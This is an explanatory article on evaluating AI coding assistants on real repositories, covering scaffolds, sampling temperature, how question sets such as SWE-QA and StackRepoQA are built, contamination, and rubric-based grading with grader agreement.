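# Testing AI coding assistants on real repositories: question sets, repeated trials and the reliability of single runs at low temperature

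## Background: how a test of a coding assistant produces a score

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions about software or to change it. Developers ask it where a setting takes effect, why a class postpones some work, or what will break if they delete a function. There are many assistants, and most can run on more than one model, so a team choosing between them often runs a test. The team writes questions about code it knows well, asks each candidate the same questions, scores the answers and compares the totals.

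### The repository and the assistant

The code in such a test sits in a repository, which GitHub's *About Git* defines as all the files and folders of a project together with the revision history of each file. Git, the most popular program for keeping that history, stores it as a series of snapshots called commits, so a tester can pick one commit and give every assistant the same code. Repositories vary widely in size. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions on 15 open-source Python projects, which range from about 11,000 lines of code in the web library requests to about 780,000 in the algebra system sympy.

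A coding assistant has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a search on its own. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the program around the model that supplies context, offers tools and decides when work ends. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model-scaffold pair. Two assistants that share a model but have different scaffolds can get widely different scores.

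Much of a scaffold's work is bringing code to the model. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) explain the need for this by distinguishing what a model retains from training in its weights from what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in while it answers. The weights are an unreliable source of information about a particular repository, because the next commit may make them out of date and because models recall specific facts from training less reliably than they read them from the context window. But a large repository does not fit into the window, and accuracy drops as irrelevant text accumulates there, so something has to select the relevant code for each question.

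Direct prompting skips this step. The model gets only the question and answers from what it learned in training. This can work for a well-known open-source library but is unlikely to work for a company's private code.

With retrieval, the scaffold prepares an index in advance. It cuts the repository into chunks, and a second, smaller model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the scaffold converts it in the same way, finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's and pastes them into the context window. Peng and colleagues supplied the ten closest chunks for each question. They tried both single-function chunks and overlapping windows of 500 lines. Retrieval can miss relevant code because similar wording does not guarantee relevance, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a class from its methods.

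An agent does its own search for the relevant code. The scaffold gives the model tools, typically a text search, a file viewer and a command line, and runs a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and writes again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied agents with a limit of 30 steps, at which point the scaffold forced the model to answer with whatever it had found. These agents made more than ten tool calls per question on average.

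Peng and colleagues ran six models with each of these methods and had another language model score the answers out of 100. The table shows the results for three of the six models. It also shows how much text each method gave a model per question, averaged over all six.

| Method | Input tokens per question | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Kimi K2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 94 | 50.80 | 51.47 | 61.41 |
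| Retrieval, one function per chunk | 3,042 | 63.40 | 60.08 | 66.57 |
| Retrieval, overlapping windows | 6,302 | 64.86 | 62.44 | 66.79 |
| Agent (SWE-agent) | 126,026 | 57.44 | 67.72 | 69.20 |
| Agent (OpenHands) | 87,045 | 65.88 | 66.18 | 70.79 |

Access to the code helped every model. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.1 improved further with the agents, though they read more than ten times as much text. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the smallest of the six models, did worse with SWE-agent than with either form of retrieval. Teams that run models on their own machines often use models of about this size, so they cannot assume that the more elaborate scaffold is better.

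Scaffolds can also combine the methods by giving an agent a retrieval index as one of its tools. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared such an agent with one that delegated the search to a second agent, which worked through the files with command-line tools and reported back a condensed result. Across four models, the agent with the index answered 65.2% of the SWE-QA questions correctly and the delegating agent 46.2%. With one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 89.3% and 39.7%. The experiment covers only two designs from one software framework, so it does not settle which approach is better in general. But two assistants running on the same model differed by almost 50 percentage points, so a test meant to compare models has to keep the scaffold fixed.

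### How a model writes an answer

Whatever the scaffold, the model produces text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the procedure in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one occasion to the next. Given all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. A part of the software called the decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again with the longer text. An agent's tool call is also text and is produced the same way.

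If the vocabulary has *K* tokens and token *i* has the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the softmax gives that token the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

The exponential function makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. *T* is the temperature, which the user sets. Dividing the scores by a small *T* increases the differences between them, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. A large *T* shrinks the differences and gives the other tokens more probability. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens.

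Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The lower three rows of the table give the tokens' probabilities as percentages, and the row for *T* = 0.1 follows from the same formula.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
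| 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.001% | below 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent would do something other than look up the order in more than a third of cases. At 0.1, it would do something else in about one case in 100,000. The rate is this low only because the top token's score is well ahead of the next. Two nearly tied tokens would still split the probability between them at 0.1.

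The decoder usually samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on its starting state. A number called the seed sets this state. If the seed, the probabilities and the sequence of draws are the same, the decoder picks the same tokens.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Temperature 0 is meant to do this. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, so programs treat zero as a special case. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, states that "Zero means greedy sampling", and the code switches off the other sampling settings when a user chooses it. The seed then has no effect. At a temperature of 0.1, the decoder still draws each token at random, though from a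 very lopsided distribution.

### From answers to a score

A question set is the fixed list of questions or tasks about a repository that a tester uses to score assistants. A trial is one attempt by one assistant at one question. A run is one pass through the whole set, with one trial per question. If a team gives an assistant 40 questions on Monday and repeats them on Tuesday, it has made two runs and 80 trials, two per question.

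Each trial receives a mark. In the simplest scheme this is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, while SWE-QA uses a scale up to 100. The assistant's score is the average of these marks over all questions and all trials. With *N* questions, *K* trials of each, and *s<sub>ik</sub>* as the mark for trial *k* of question *i*,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik}$$

A question that the assistant passes in three of four trials contributes 0.75 to the average. With a single trial, it contributes either 1 or 0, and the score doesn't show that another trial could have given the opposite result.

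Bjarnason and colleagues report that most researchers nevertheless run an agent exactly once on each task and publish the fraction of tasks it solved. Researchers often use a low temperature for these single runs. Peng and colleagues set every model's temperature to 0 to keep randomness out of their results, and Choi and colleagues also ran their agents at 0. Anthropic advises running several trials per task because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

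Chance can affect the average through run-to-run noise and question noise, and low temperature can affect only the first. Run-to-run noise is variation between trials with the same model, question and settings. For example, an assistant might pass a question one day and fail it the next. Question noise arises because the set contains only some of the questions the team could have asked. A different 40 questions might have included more of what one assistant happens to be good at.

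Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and gives an example in which all the uncertainty comes from the questions. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each would give the same answers on a second run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The lead of two means very little, because a new set of 100 equally good questions would typically move a model's total by about five in either direction, however repeatable the model is.

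Whether question noise matters depends on what the team wants to know. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on that whole population. This fits a team choosing an assistant for daily work, since its developers will mostly ask questions that are not in the test. Wang allows for exceptions, such as a driving test with published questions, where only the answers to those questions count. A team with a fixed list of checks that an assistant must pass before every release is in a similar position and needs to account only for run-to-run noise.

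Repeating each question and averaging the marks reduces run-to-run noise but not question noise, while adding new questions reduces both.

### A local test with 40 questions

Local inference means running a model on one's own hardware instead of sending requests to a company's servers. It requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Free programs for running these models include llama.cpp, which is popular for laptops and single workstations; Ollama, which downloads and starts a model with one command; and vLLM, which suits machines with large graphics processors that serve many requests at once.

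Teams often run models locally for privacy, since proprietary source code stays on their own machines, and to save money. An agent at the OpenHands average in the table above would read about 3.5 million tokens in one run through 40 questions. A hosted service charges for each token, whereas another run on a team's own machine takes only electricity and time. Local inference also gives the team control over the test conditions. A downloaded model file doesn't change, whereas a vendor can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Hydari and Iqbal add that setting a seed usually cannot remove the variation that arises inside a managed service, because the customer doesn't control how the servers group and process requests. Those who host a model themselves may be able to control some of this. A single run therefore seems as if it should be enough for a local test at low temperature.

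Suppose a team has written 40 questions about one repository, which is a realistic number. SWE-QA has 48 questions per repository, and Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small set. The team wants to install one of two open-weight models, A and B. It runs both on its own machine, inside the same scaffold, at temperature 0.1, and asks each model every question once. Each answer gets a pass or a fail. Model A answers 27 of the 40 questions correctly (67.5%) and model B answers 23 (57.5%). The team now has to decide whether A is the better model.

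## How a set of developer questions is built for a repository

The team's result of 27 against 23 is for 40 particular questions, and what it means for daily work depends on where those questions came from. People who build question sets mostly follow the same steps in the same order, and every step changes which questions remain. They choose a repository and one version of it to use throughout, collect questions, discard the unusable ones, reword the rest, balance the question types, write reference answers and check the result.

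It helps to check whether a developer would ask each question in the finished set, whether the answer depends on this repository, and whether a model could have memorised the answer in training. These criteria can conflict. For example, questions from a public website are realistic because real people posted them, but because they are public, they are also likely to be in a model's training data.

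### Fixing the version of the code

A reference answer is correct only for a particular version of the code. If someone later moves a function or changes a default, an assistant that reads the new code correctly will disagree with the old answer. Testers therefore record the commit each answer was written for.

Questions taken from old conversations may each need a different commit. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) attaches a project, a commit and a line number to every question and supplies scripts that fetch the right version. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from dated GitHub threads and looks up the commit closest in time to each thread.

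### SWE-QA from start to finish

Peng and colleagues began with 77,100 GitHub issues, which are public threads where people report problems with a project or ask about it. The issues came from 12 Python projects that also supply the tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix real bugs. To focus on substantial threads, they kept the 41,955 issues with at least 1,000 characters of text. They then had a language model read each issue and extract questions about understanding the code, with instructions to ignore bug reports and keep each question to about 20 words. This produced 127,415 questions, about three per issue.

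Two annotators with three years of development experience read a random 1,000 of these and sorted them by what the asker wanted to know. They started without a fixed list of categories, settled disagreements by discussion, and ended up with four question words and three intentions under each. GPT-5 then sorted the other 126,415 questions into the same scheme, which gave the shares in the table.

| Type | Share of questions in the issues | Share in SWE-QA | Intentions |
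|---|---|---|---|
| What | 13.3% | 25% | Architecture, concepts and definitions, dependencies |
| Why | 23.1% | 25% | Design rationale, purpose, performance |
| Where | 28.4% | 25% | Data and control flow, location of a feature, location of an identifier |
| How | 35.2% | 25% | System design, algorithms, use of APIs and frameworks |

Peng and colleagues did not use the developers' own questions beyond this point. For each intention, they wrote seed templates with gaps for names, such as "What are the subclasses that inherit from the <Class> class?" They then ran a parser over each of the 15 repositories in the final set to list the files, classes and functions and record which functions call each other and which files import each other. For each new question, they picked one function or class, gave a language model a description of it and its surroundings along with seed questions from one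 category, and asked it to write a single question from this material.

The prompt required a question that was "As difficult and complex as possible", needed several steps of reasoning and could not be answered by simple retrieval. The finished questions average 28.6 words. One published example asks what a method returns, but identifies the method only as the one "that enables the test helper class representing pathlib.Path objects" to work with Python's path conversion function. A developer with the file open would use the method's name. Omitting the name makes the question harder for an assistant by preventing a text search for it, but developers' questions are seldom hard in that way.

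The questions require a lot of reading. On average, an answer involves 8.7 functions in 3.2 files, and 77.6% of the questions need more than one file. These figures describe only the generated questions, so they don't show that the questions in the original issues involved as much code.

Peng and colleagues also used a language model to draft the reference answers from retrieved code, with help from four experienced developers. Two experts then answered each question independently and compared their answers, and a third joined when they seriously disagreed. The final answers average 267 words, and the manual corrections changed about 42 words per answer, so much of the model's wording probably survives. Last, the reviewers removed ambiguous questions and answers they could not ground in the code. They kept 48 questions per repository, 12 of each type, although the paper's statistics list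 47 for the web framework Flask.

Including equal numbers of each question type makes the types easier to compare, but it doesn't match their mix in the issues. This hardly affects the average score. With the OpenHands agent, the six models average 67.9 out of 100 on the balanced set and would average 68.2 if the types were weighted by their shares in the issues. The mix can matter more when comparing models. Kimi K2 scored 4.3 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-30B on How questions but 3.2 points lower on Why questions, so either model could come out ahead depending on which type made up most of the set.

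### Questions that people really asked

Most other builders of question sets start from real questions and try to keep them. But a question on a public site usually comes with assumptions that someone who has only the code does not share.

The largest source of questions is Stack Overflow, where programmers ask for help and can mark one reply as accepted. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, used it to build StackRepoQA. They chose 420 active Java projects and searched an archive of the site for each project's name, which gave 233,175 matches. They then sampled seven to ten of the matching questions with accepted answers for each project, and dropped projects that had fewer than seven. That left 1,318 questions on 134 projects. They kept the askers' wording because a model that rewrites a question may add a hint about the solution.

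A name search is a crude way to match questions to code. A developer with more than 15 years of Java experience read all 1,318 questions and found that 249 of them, or 19%, had nothing to do with the project. Alebachew and colleagues marked these and kept them as controls. Many of the remaining questions are about using a library rather than its own code. In one, the asker can't insert data into a Cassandra database from a web service built with the Dropwizard framework. The cause may well be in the asker's own code, which is in neither project's repository.

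Code review produces questions tied much more closely to the code. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and reviewers comment on individual lines. Mohammed and colleagues sorted 100 random comments by hand for each of three programming languages. Comments that called for reasoning about the code made up 49% in Python, 35% in C++ and 23% in Java. In the rest, people discussed what the program should do or suggested small edits such as a better name. A language model then reworded comments as questions and judged whether each was suitable for a coding assistant. On average, 78% of the questions it approved were suitable, against 39% for a keyword search. The model judged suitability better after rewording a comment than before. Three of the researchers had to agree on each question, and they took the first five suitable ones per language, 15 in all.

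One of their C++ examples shows why rewording is necessary. A reviewer had written "Why did you switch to std:map:at?" An assistant that sees only the finished code can't know about the switch. The reworded question is whether reading this map with `at` differs from reading it with square brackets. The answer depends on the surrounding code. The method is declared `const`, so it may not modify the object. Square brackets can insert a missing key into a map, so the compiler would reject them here.

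Two of the sets use GitHub issues more directly than SWE-QA does. *CoReQA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.6 million issues from 218 repositories and kept text-only issues that included code and had at least three comments with positive reactions from other users. A language model turned each issue's title and description into a question and its comments into a reference answer, which left 1,563 pairs from 176 repositories. Kim and colleagues collected 25,656 issues that projects had labelled as questions or requests for help. A model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each thread, such as whether someone other than the asker had solved the problem and whether the asker had confirmed it. The final set has 3,286 threads from 214 repositories in seven languages. Each item remains a conversation, in which a second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions.

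Issues are a flawed test of understanding because they often include error logs and file names that lead an assistant straight to the relevant code. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RepoProbe* by using GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a repository where people tend to ask how something works or why. They began with 5,233 answered threads. A model picked out 2,613 that were about understanding code, further automated checks left 1,107, and human reviewers reduced these to 500. In 225 of the 500, the researchers had merged material from linked pages into the text so that the question made sense offline.

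Forum posts still differ from what developers type into an assistant, because people usually post after failing to find the answer themselves, and they write for strangers. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) used developers' own sessions with a coding agent. They sampled 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, whose users had consented to research use, and found 14,603 that concerned code. From these they chose 300 with about the same mix of tasks, technical fields and user roles as the whole, then narrowed them to 129.

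The record of a session includes no commit from which to restore the user's starting files, and it contains only what the agent read or ran. Shi and colleagues used other agents to rebuild these files from the record, fill gaps by inference or from public sources, and undo the changes made during the session. To test a reconstruction, they repeated the original tool calls in order and compared the results with the recorded ones. The mean agreement was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rebuilt workspaces still lacked important files after people had checked them.

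These sessions come closest to real use, but most requests are to build or change software rather than explain it. The builders also favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones, so the tasks may be typical of the users' work in their mix of topics but not in their difficulty.

Experts can also write questions from scratch. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) hired professional software engineers to write 124 questions that a developer might ask when joining a project, studying its architecture, investigating odd behaviour or reviewing its security. The engineers also wrote a reference solution for each question, and three other experts examined every item. The questions' realism depends on the engineers' judgement, because the questions did not come up in the course of work.

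### Whether the answer depends on the repository

A question can mention a repository and still be answerable without understanding it. Yang and colleagues' human reviewers discarded more than half of the candidate questions they inspected, mainly for this reason, even though a language model had already approved all of them as being about the code. Kim and colleagues' seven screening questions don't cover this problem.

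Builders can measure how much a question depends on the repository by asking it with and without the code. Chen and colleagues did this with three models, which averaged 6.37 out of 10 for accuracy without code and 6.40 with ten retrieved pieces of the repository. For 44 questions on small repositories, the entire repository fit in one model's input, and including it raised the model's accuracy only from 5.81 to 5.94. On SWE-QA, by contrast, retrieval raised the scores of the three models in the earlier table by 5 to 14 points out of 100.

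The CoReQA result has several possible explanations. The search may have retrieved the wrong code, because it matched words rather than meaning. The questions also include code copied from the issues, so an assistant may already have had what it needed. Or the models may have already known the answers. Whatever the cause, a question set can't show which assistant uses the code better if access to the code makes no difference.

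An algorithm can also generate the questions. Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, did this for three robotics systems. They ran each system and recorded which components exchanged messages. The algorithm then went through the combinations, asking for example whether one component sends messages on a given channel. It produced 29,406 questions, with answers computed from the running systems. The prompt included the full list of connections, so answering required careful reading but no prior knowledge of the project. Nine models answered a sample of 1,230 questions and averaged 98.2% correct. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 were on one type of question, so almost all the other questions were too easy to separate the models.

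Raghavendra and colleagues' questions depend on both the code and what it does when it runs. One asks why replies sent through SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes reach the wrong user. Part of the explanation is in the source code. The database allows two contacts to have the same reply address, and the program takes whichever it finds first. But the reference answer also requires evidence from a live system, including a series of replies to one address that reach different users and a reply that matches no contact. To get this evidence, an agent has to install the program, create the conflicting contacts and send test messages. Even a very good model would fail with a scaffold that offers only a text search and a file viewer.

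### Whether the model could have memorised the answer

Language models learn from huge collections of public text and code. If those collections included the test questions or their answers, the test is contaminated, and a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. With repository questions, the model could recall the original discussion, the code itself, or both.

StackRepoQA provides the most direct evidence. Alebachew and colleagues gave 482 of its questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o without any code, and compared scores on questions posted before and after each model's training data ended. Claude averaged 6.59 out of 10 on the earlier questions and 5.44 on the later ones, while GPT-4o averaged 6.97 and 5.97. Both drops were statistically significant (p = 0.0009 and p = 0.0024). Some answers also repeated the accepted Stack Overflow reply almost word for word, including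 its unusual phrases. The models averaged 7.27 on questions unrelated to the project and 6.73 on related ones, though this difference was not statistically significant.

The near-copies are the strongest evidence of memorisation because they are hard to explain without it. The high scores on unrelated questions are weaker evidence, since those may simply be easier questions about Java. The drop after the cutoff fits memorisation but could have other causes, since newer questions may be harder or concern newer versions of a library. If the models lacked only facts that the repository could supply, access to the code should have narrowed the gap, but it didn't. With retrieval, the scores were 7.00 before the cutoff and 5.68 after it. The retrieval may have been too weak to help, or the later questions may have been harder.

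Kim and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Their best model solved 29.1% of the issues from popular repositories of any age but only 16.5% of those from repositories created after November 2024. They then automatically generated 50 new repositories, which no model could have seen in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74% of the problems in these, compared with 11.3% in the recent real repositories, so unfamiliar code alone was not enough to make it fail. Kim and colleagues conclude that the recent repositories were hard mainly because they used frameworks that had changed since the model's training. The generated repositories also had better documentation, which may have made them easier. Still, the results suggest that a model can benefit from having learned the version of a library that a repository uses, even if it hasn't memorised any answers.

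On SWE-QA the difference is smaller. Peng and colleagues took 12 of their repositories from SWE-bench and three from SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection meant to contain less material that models have already seen. The average score was 68.59 on the first group and 64.98 on the second, a drop of 3.61 points. Peng and colleagues say only that reduced leakage may be related to the drop. They are right to be cautious, because scores on the 12 SWE-bench repositories range from 62.0 for the code checker pylint to 75.4 for Flask, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Three repositories picked at random from a group this varied could easily average 3.6 points less than the others.

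Builders of question sets have tried several ways to avoid code that models saw in training. Yang and colleagues accept only repositories created since January 2024, but this protects less as newer models train on more recent data. Kim and colleagues can rerun their automated procedure on newer repositories. Raghavendra and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source on the same terms. They expect companies to leave such code out of commercial models' training data, though they grant that this isn't certain. They found no clear sign of memorised solutions in the test-writing and refactoring tasks of SWE Atlas, but they did not check the 124 questions.

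Memorisation distorts a comparison of two models most when it helps one more than the other. On a public repository, the model with the later training cutoff may have been trained on discussions that were missing from the other's training data, and part of its lead may come from that. The table shows the results of the three tests for each set.

| Question set | Would a developer ask this? | Does the answer depend on the repository? | Could a model have memorised it? |
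|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-QA, by Peng and colleagues | Doubtful, since a model wrote the questions to be hard | Yes, usually on several files | The code, yes; the questions are new |
| StackRepoQA, by Alebachew and colleagues | Yes, in these words | Often not | Yes, and some answers look memorised |
| RubberDuckBench, by Mohammed and colleagues | Yes, in other words | Yes, on a particular line | Yes, the code and the comments are public |
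| RepoProbe, by Yang and colleagues | Yes, sometimes with added context | Yes, after human checks | Yes, if its training data extends past early 2024 |
| CoReQA, by Chen and colleagues | Yes, in a model's words | The scores give little sign of it | Yes |
| CodeAssistBench, by Kim and colleagues | Yes, as a conversation | Unclear, with no filter for it | Yes, though less so for the recent repositories |
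| SWE Atlas, by Raghavendra and colleagues | Plausibly, though experts wrote them for the test | Yes, including how the program runs | Less likely |
| Trace2Eval, by Shi and colleagues | Yes, but mostly as a task | Yes, on the user's own files | Unlikely, since the sessions are not public |

### A plan for 40 questions about a team's own code

A team that tests assistants on its own private repository has two advantages over all these builders. The code and the discussions about it were probably never in any training data, and the team can easily ask the people who know the right answers. The plan below is for the team comparing models A and B.

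The team freezes the code at a recent commit, records the commit's identifier and makes a copy without any later history. Otherwise, an agent with a command line could read in a later commit how someone solved the problem in the question. The copy should also exclude the question set, and the agent should have no network access.

A team can collect real questions from its chat, code reviews, issue tracker, the notes of recent joiners and, if people agree, developers' past sessions with assistants. Yang and colleagues kept about 10% of their threads and Kim and colleagues 13%. At those rates, a set of 40 questions requires 300 to 400 raw messages. If the team can't find that many, it can ask each developer to write down every question that comes up during a week. Running SWE-QA's template method on the repository would be quicker, but it would produce questions that nobody had asked.

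The people building the set then filter the questions by hand. They remove questions about plans and opinions, questions that the code at the chosen commit can't answer, and questions whose answer would be the same for any project. If the scaffold doesn't let the assistant run the program, they also remove questions that require running it. It's also worth taking at most one or two questions from any one thread or function, because a model that misunderstands a function will probably get all the questions about it wrong.

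Questions should be reworded as little as possible. For example, the chat message "does this still hit the cache if the customer is suspended?" might become "Does `get_invoice` in the billing service still read from the cache when the customer's account is suspended?" The new version adds what the asker could see on the screen, without hinting at the answer. The team should keep the original next to it so that a second person can check that the meaning hasn't changed. If a model helps with the rewording, the team shouldn't tell it to make the questions harder.

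The team sorts its raw questions by type and gives each type the same share of the 40-question set as it has of the raw questions. The shares that Peng and colleagues found in GitHub issues would give about 14 How questions, 12 Where, 9 Why and 5 What, but the team's own counts are a better guide to its needs.

One developer who knows the code writes a reference answer to each question and notes the files and lines that support it. A second developer answers the question without seeing the first answer. If they disagree and can't settle it by looking at the code, the question is probably too vague to use. For questions about behaviour, a short script that demonstrates the answer is better than an argument. Mohammed and colleagues wrote such scripts for their questions. Neither model A nor model B should draft the answers, because the reference would then reflect what that model tends to mention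 and how it phrases things.

Before the comparison, the team asks a third model all the questions without giving it the code. If it gets one right, the question is general or the answer is easy to guess, and the team should replace it. Using model A or B for this would bias the set, because it would remove questions that one of them finds easy. The team also needs a few spare questions for adjusting the scaffold and the prompts, so that nobody tunes these on the 40 questions used in the comparison.

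Even with a careful question set, a team that tests on only one repository can't be certain how an assistant will perform on its other projects. In SWE-QA, Qwen3-Coder-30B with the OpenHands agent averaged 74.4 on Flask and 56.0 on pylint. Kimi K2 scored 6.6 points higher than Qwen on pylint but 1.9 points lower on requests, so the ranking of two models may also change from one codebase to the next.

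The team can't say much about types of question either. With only five What questions, one answer changes that type's score by 20 percentage points. The team also can't tell from explanations how well a model writes code, or how it would handle the vague and half-formed questions that the filter removed. A's 67.5% doesn't measure how often A would answer everyday questions correctly, because the team removed questions with general answers, which developers often ask and which are probably the easiest for an assistant.

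## How answers are scored, and how much the scoring itself varies

The team's totals of 27 and 23 count the answers that a person or a program marked as passes. Another scoring method could have given different totals for the same 80 answers, and some methods can give the same answer a different mark when they score it again.

### Scoring methods

Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. They suit tasks in which an assistant changes the code. In SWE-bench, a code change, called a patch, solves a task if it passes every test chosen for that task. Running the same tests on the same patch nearly always gives the same result, but that result can be wrong. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a pylint task whose tests import a helper function that the task description never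 mentions, so a correct patch without that function fails. It also describes a Django task in which a patch passed even though it removed a behaviour that should have stayed, because no test covered that behaviour.

Unit tests can't score an explanation. It can instead be compared with a reference answer, but counting shared words works badly because correct answers can be worded very differently. For the C++ question about `at` and square brackets, Mohammed and colleagues point out that "yes, there is a difference if the key is missing" and "no, there is no difference if the key is present" are equally right. Testers therefore usually have a judge, either a person or a language model, read both texts and give a mark.

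A rubric is a written list of criteria by which the judge scores an answer. In a weighted checklist, each criterion is a single fact or requirement with a fixed weight. Gerek and colleagues give each criterion a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* of 1, 2 or 3 and a verdict *v<sub>i</sub>* of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Yang and colleagues score each answer out of ten. They divide nine points among one to four facts from the reference answer and give the tenth for clarity. Raghavendra and colleagues give no partial credit. They wrote an average of 10.5 yes-or-no criteria per question for SWE Atlas, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

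### A rubric for the C++ question

Mohammed and colleagues start each answer at full marks and deduct points for errors and omissions. Their rubric for the C++ question has seven points.

| Criterion | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between `at` and square brackets | 2 | 1 if the answer takes no position; 2 if it wrongly says there is no difference |
| Missing keys | 3 | 1 if it doesn't mention that the two treat missing keys differently; 1 if it doesn't mention that this code never looks up a missing key; 2 if it presents missing keys as a real concern here |
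| Use in a `const` method | 2 | 1 if it doesn't mention that the method is `const`; 1 if it doesn't explain that square brackets can't be used in such a method |

Suppose an assistant answers that `at` is safer here because it raises an error when a key is missing, whereas square brackets insert the key. This is accurate about C++ in general, but it earns at most three of the seven points. The answer gets both points for recognising a difference. It loses two for warning about missing keys, which can't occur in this code, and two more for ignoring `const`. A strict grader might deduct another point for not mentioning that the code never looks up a missing key, leaving two. The possible deductions for missing keys total four points, but the criterion is worth only three, so graders have to agree on how to combine them.

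Three of the researchers developed the rubrics and revised each one after trying it on a sample of model answers. This took an average of 12 person-hours per rubric, or about 180 for all 15 questions.

### Pass marks and partial credit

Suppose an assistant's answer earns five of the seven points in one trial. In the next trial, the assistant doesn't mention that the method is `const` and earns four. With partial credit, the score for this question falls from 0.71 to 0.57, which lowers the average over 40 questions by about 0.4 percentage points. With pass/fail scoring and a pass mark of five points, the score falls from 1 to 0 and the average drops by 2.5 percentage points. But a larger drop, from seven points to five, leaves the pass/fail score unchanged. How much a pass mark adds to the noise therefore depends on how many answers are close to it.

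When every criterion must pass, a single omission fails the answer. If an assistant has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, its average partial credit is 95%, but it passes only 60% of the time. Two trials of the same question would then give different pass-or-fail results 48% of the time. In practice, an assistant that overlooks a file may miss several criteria at once, so the criteria aren't independent, but the gap between average partial credit and the rate of full marks is still large. In Mohammed and colleagues' test, Grok 4 had the highest average score, 69.3%, but earned full marks in all three trials on only two of the 15 questions. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 averaged 62.7% and earned full marks on 26.0% of the questions.

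A strict pass rule can hide differences between models, as it does on the SimpleLogin question in SWE Atlas, about replies that reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 demonstrated the fault on a live system but never tried a reply that matched no contact. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.67 on the rubric, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code, scored 0.33. All three failed under the strict rule. That is reasonable if developers need a complete answer, but a team choosing between these models would want to know how they differed. The team should choose its rule before it sees any scores, because otherwise it could pick the one that favours the model it prefers.

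### Agreement between graders

Three of the researchers independently graded every answer in RubberDuckBench, about 900 in all. They measured their agreement by the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which compares the differences between answers with the disagreements between graders. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the formula for *k* graders as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

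*MS<sub>R</sub>* measures how much the answers' average marks differ. *MS<sub>E</sub>* measures how much graders still disagree after accounting for some being consistently stricter than others. An ICC of 1 means no such disagreement remains. If one grader gives three answers 3, 5 and 7 points and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, the ICC is 1 although they never give the same mark. The absolute-agreement version of the formula also counts the difference in strictness and gives 0.89 here.

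Mohammed and colleagues used the first version, ICC3, and found a value of 0.991 among the human graders. With a language model as judge, the value was 0.709 and some scores were off by more than 20%, so they kept the human grades. The human figure is probably close to the best anyone could achieve, because the graders had helped write the rubrics. Developers seeing a rubric for the first time would probably agree less.

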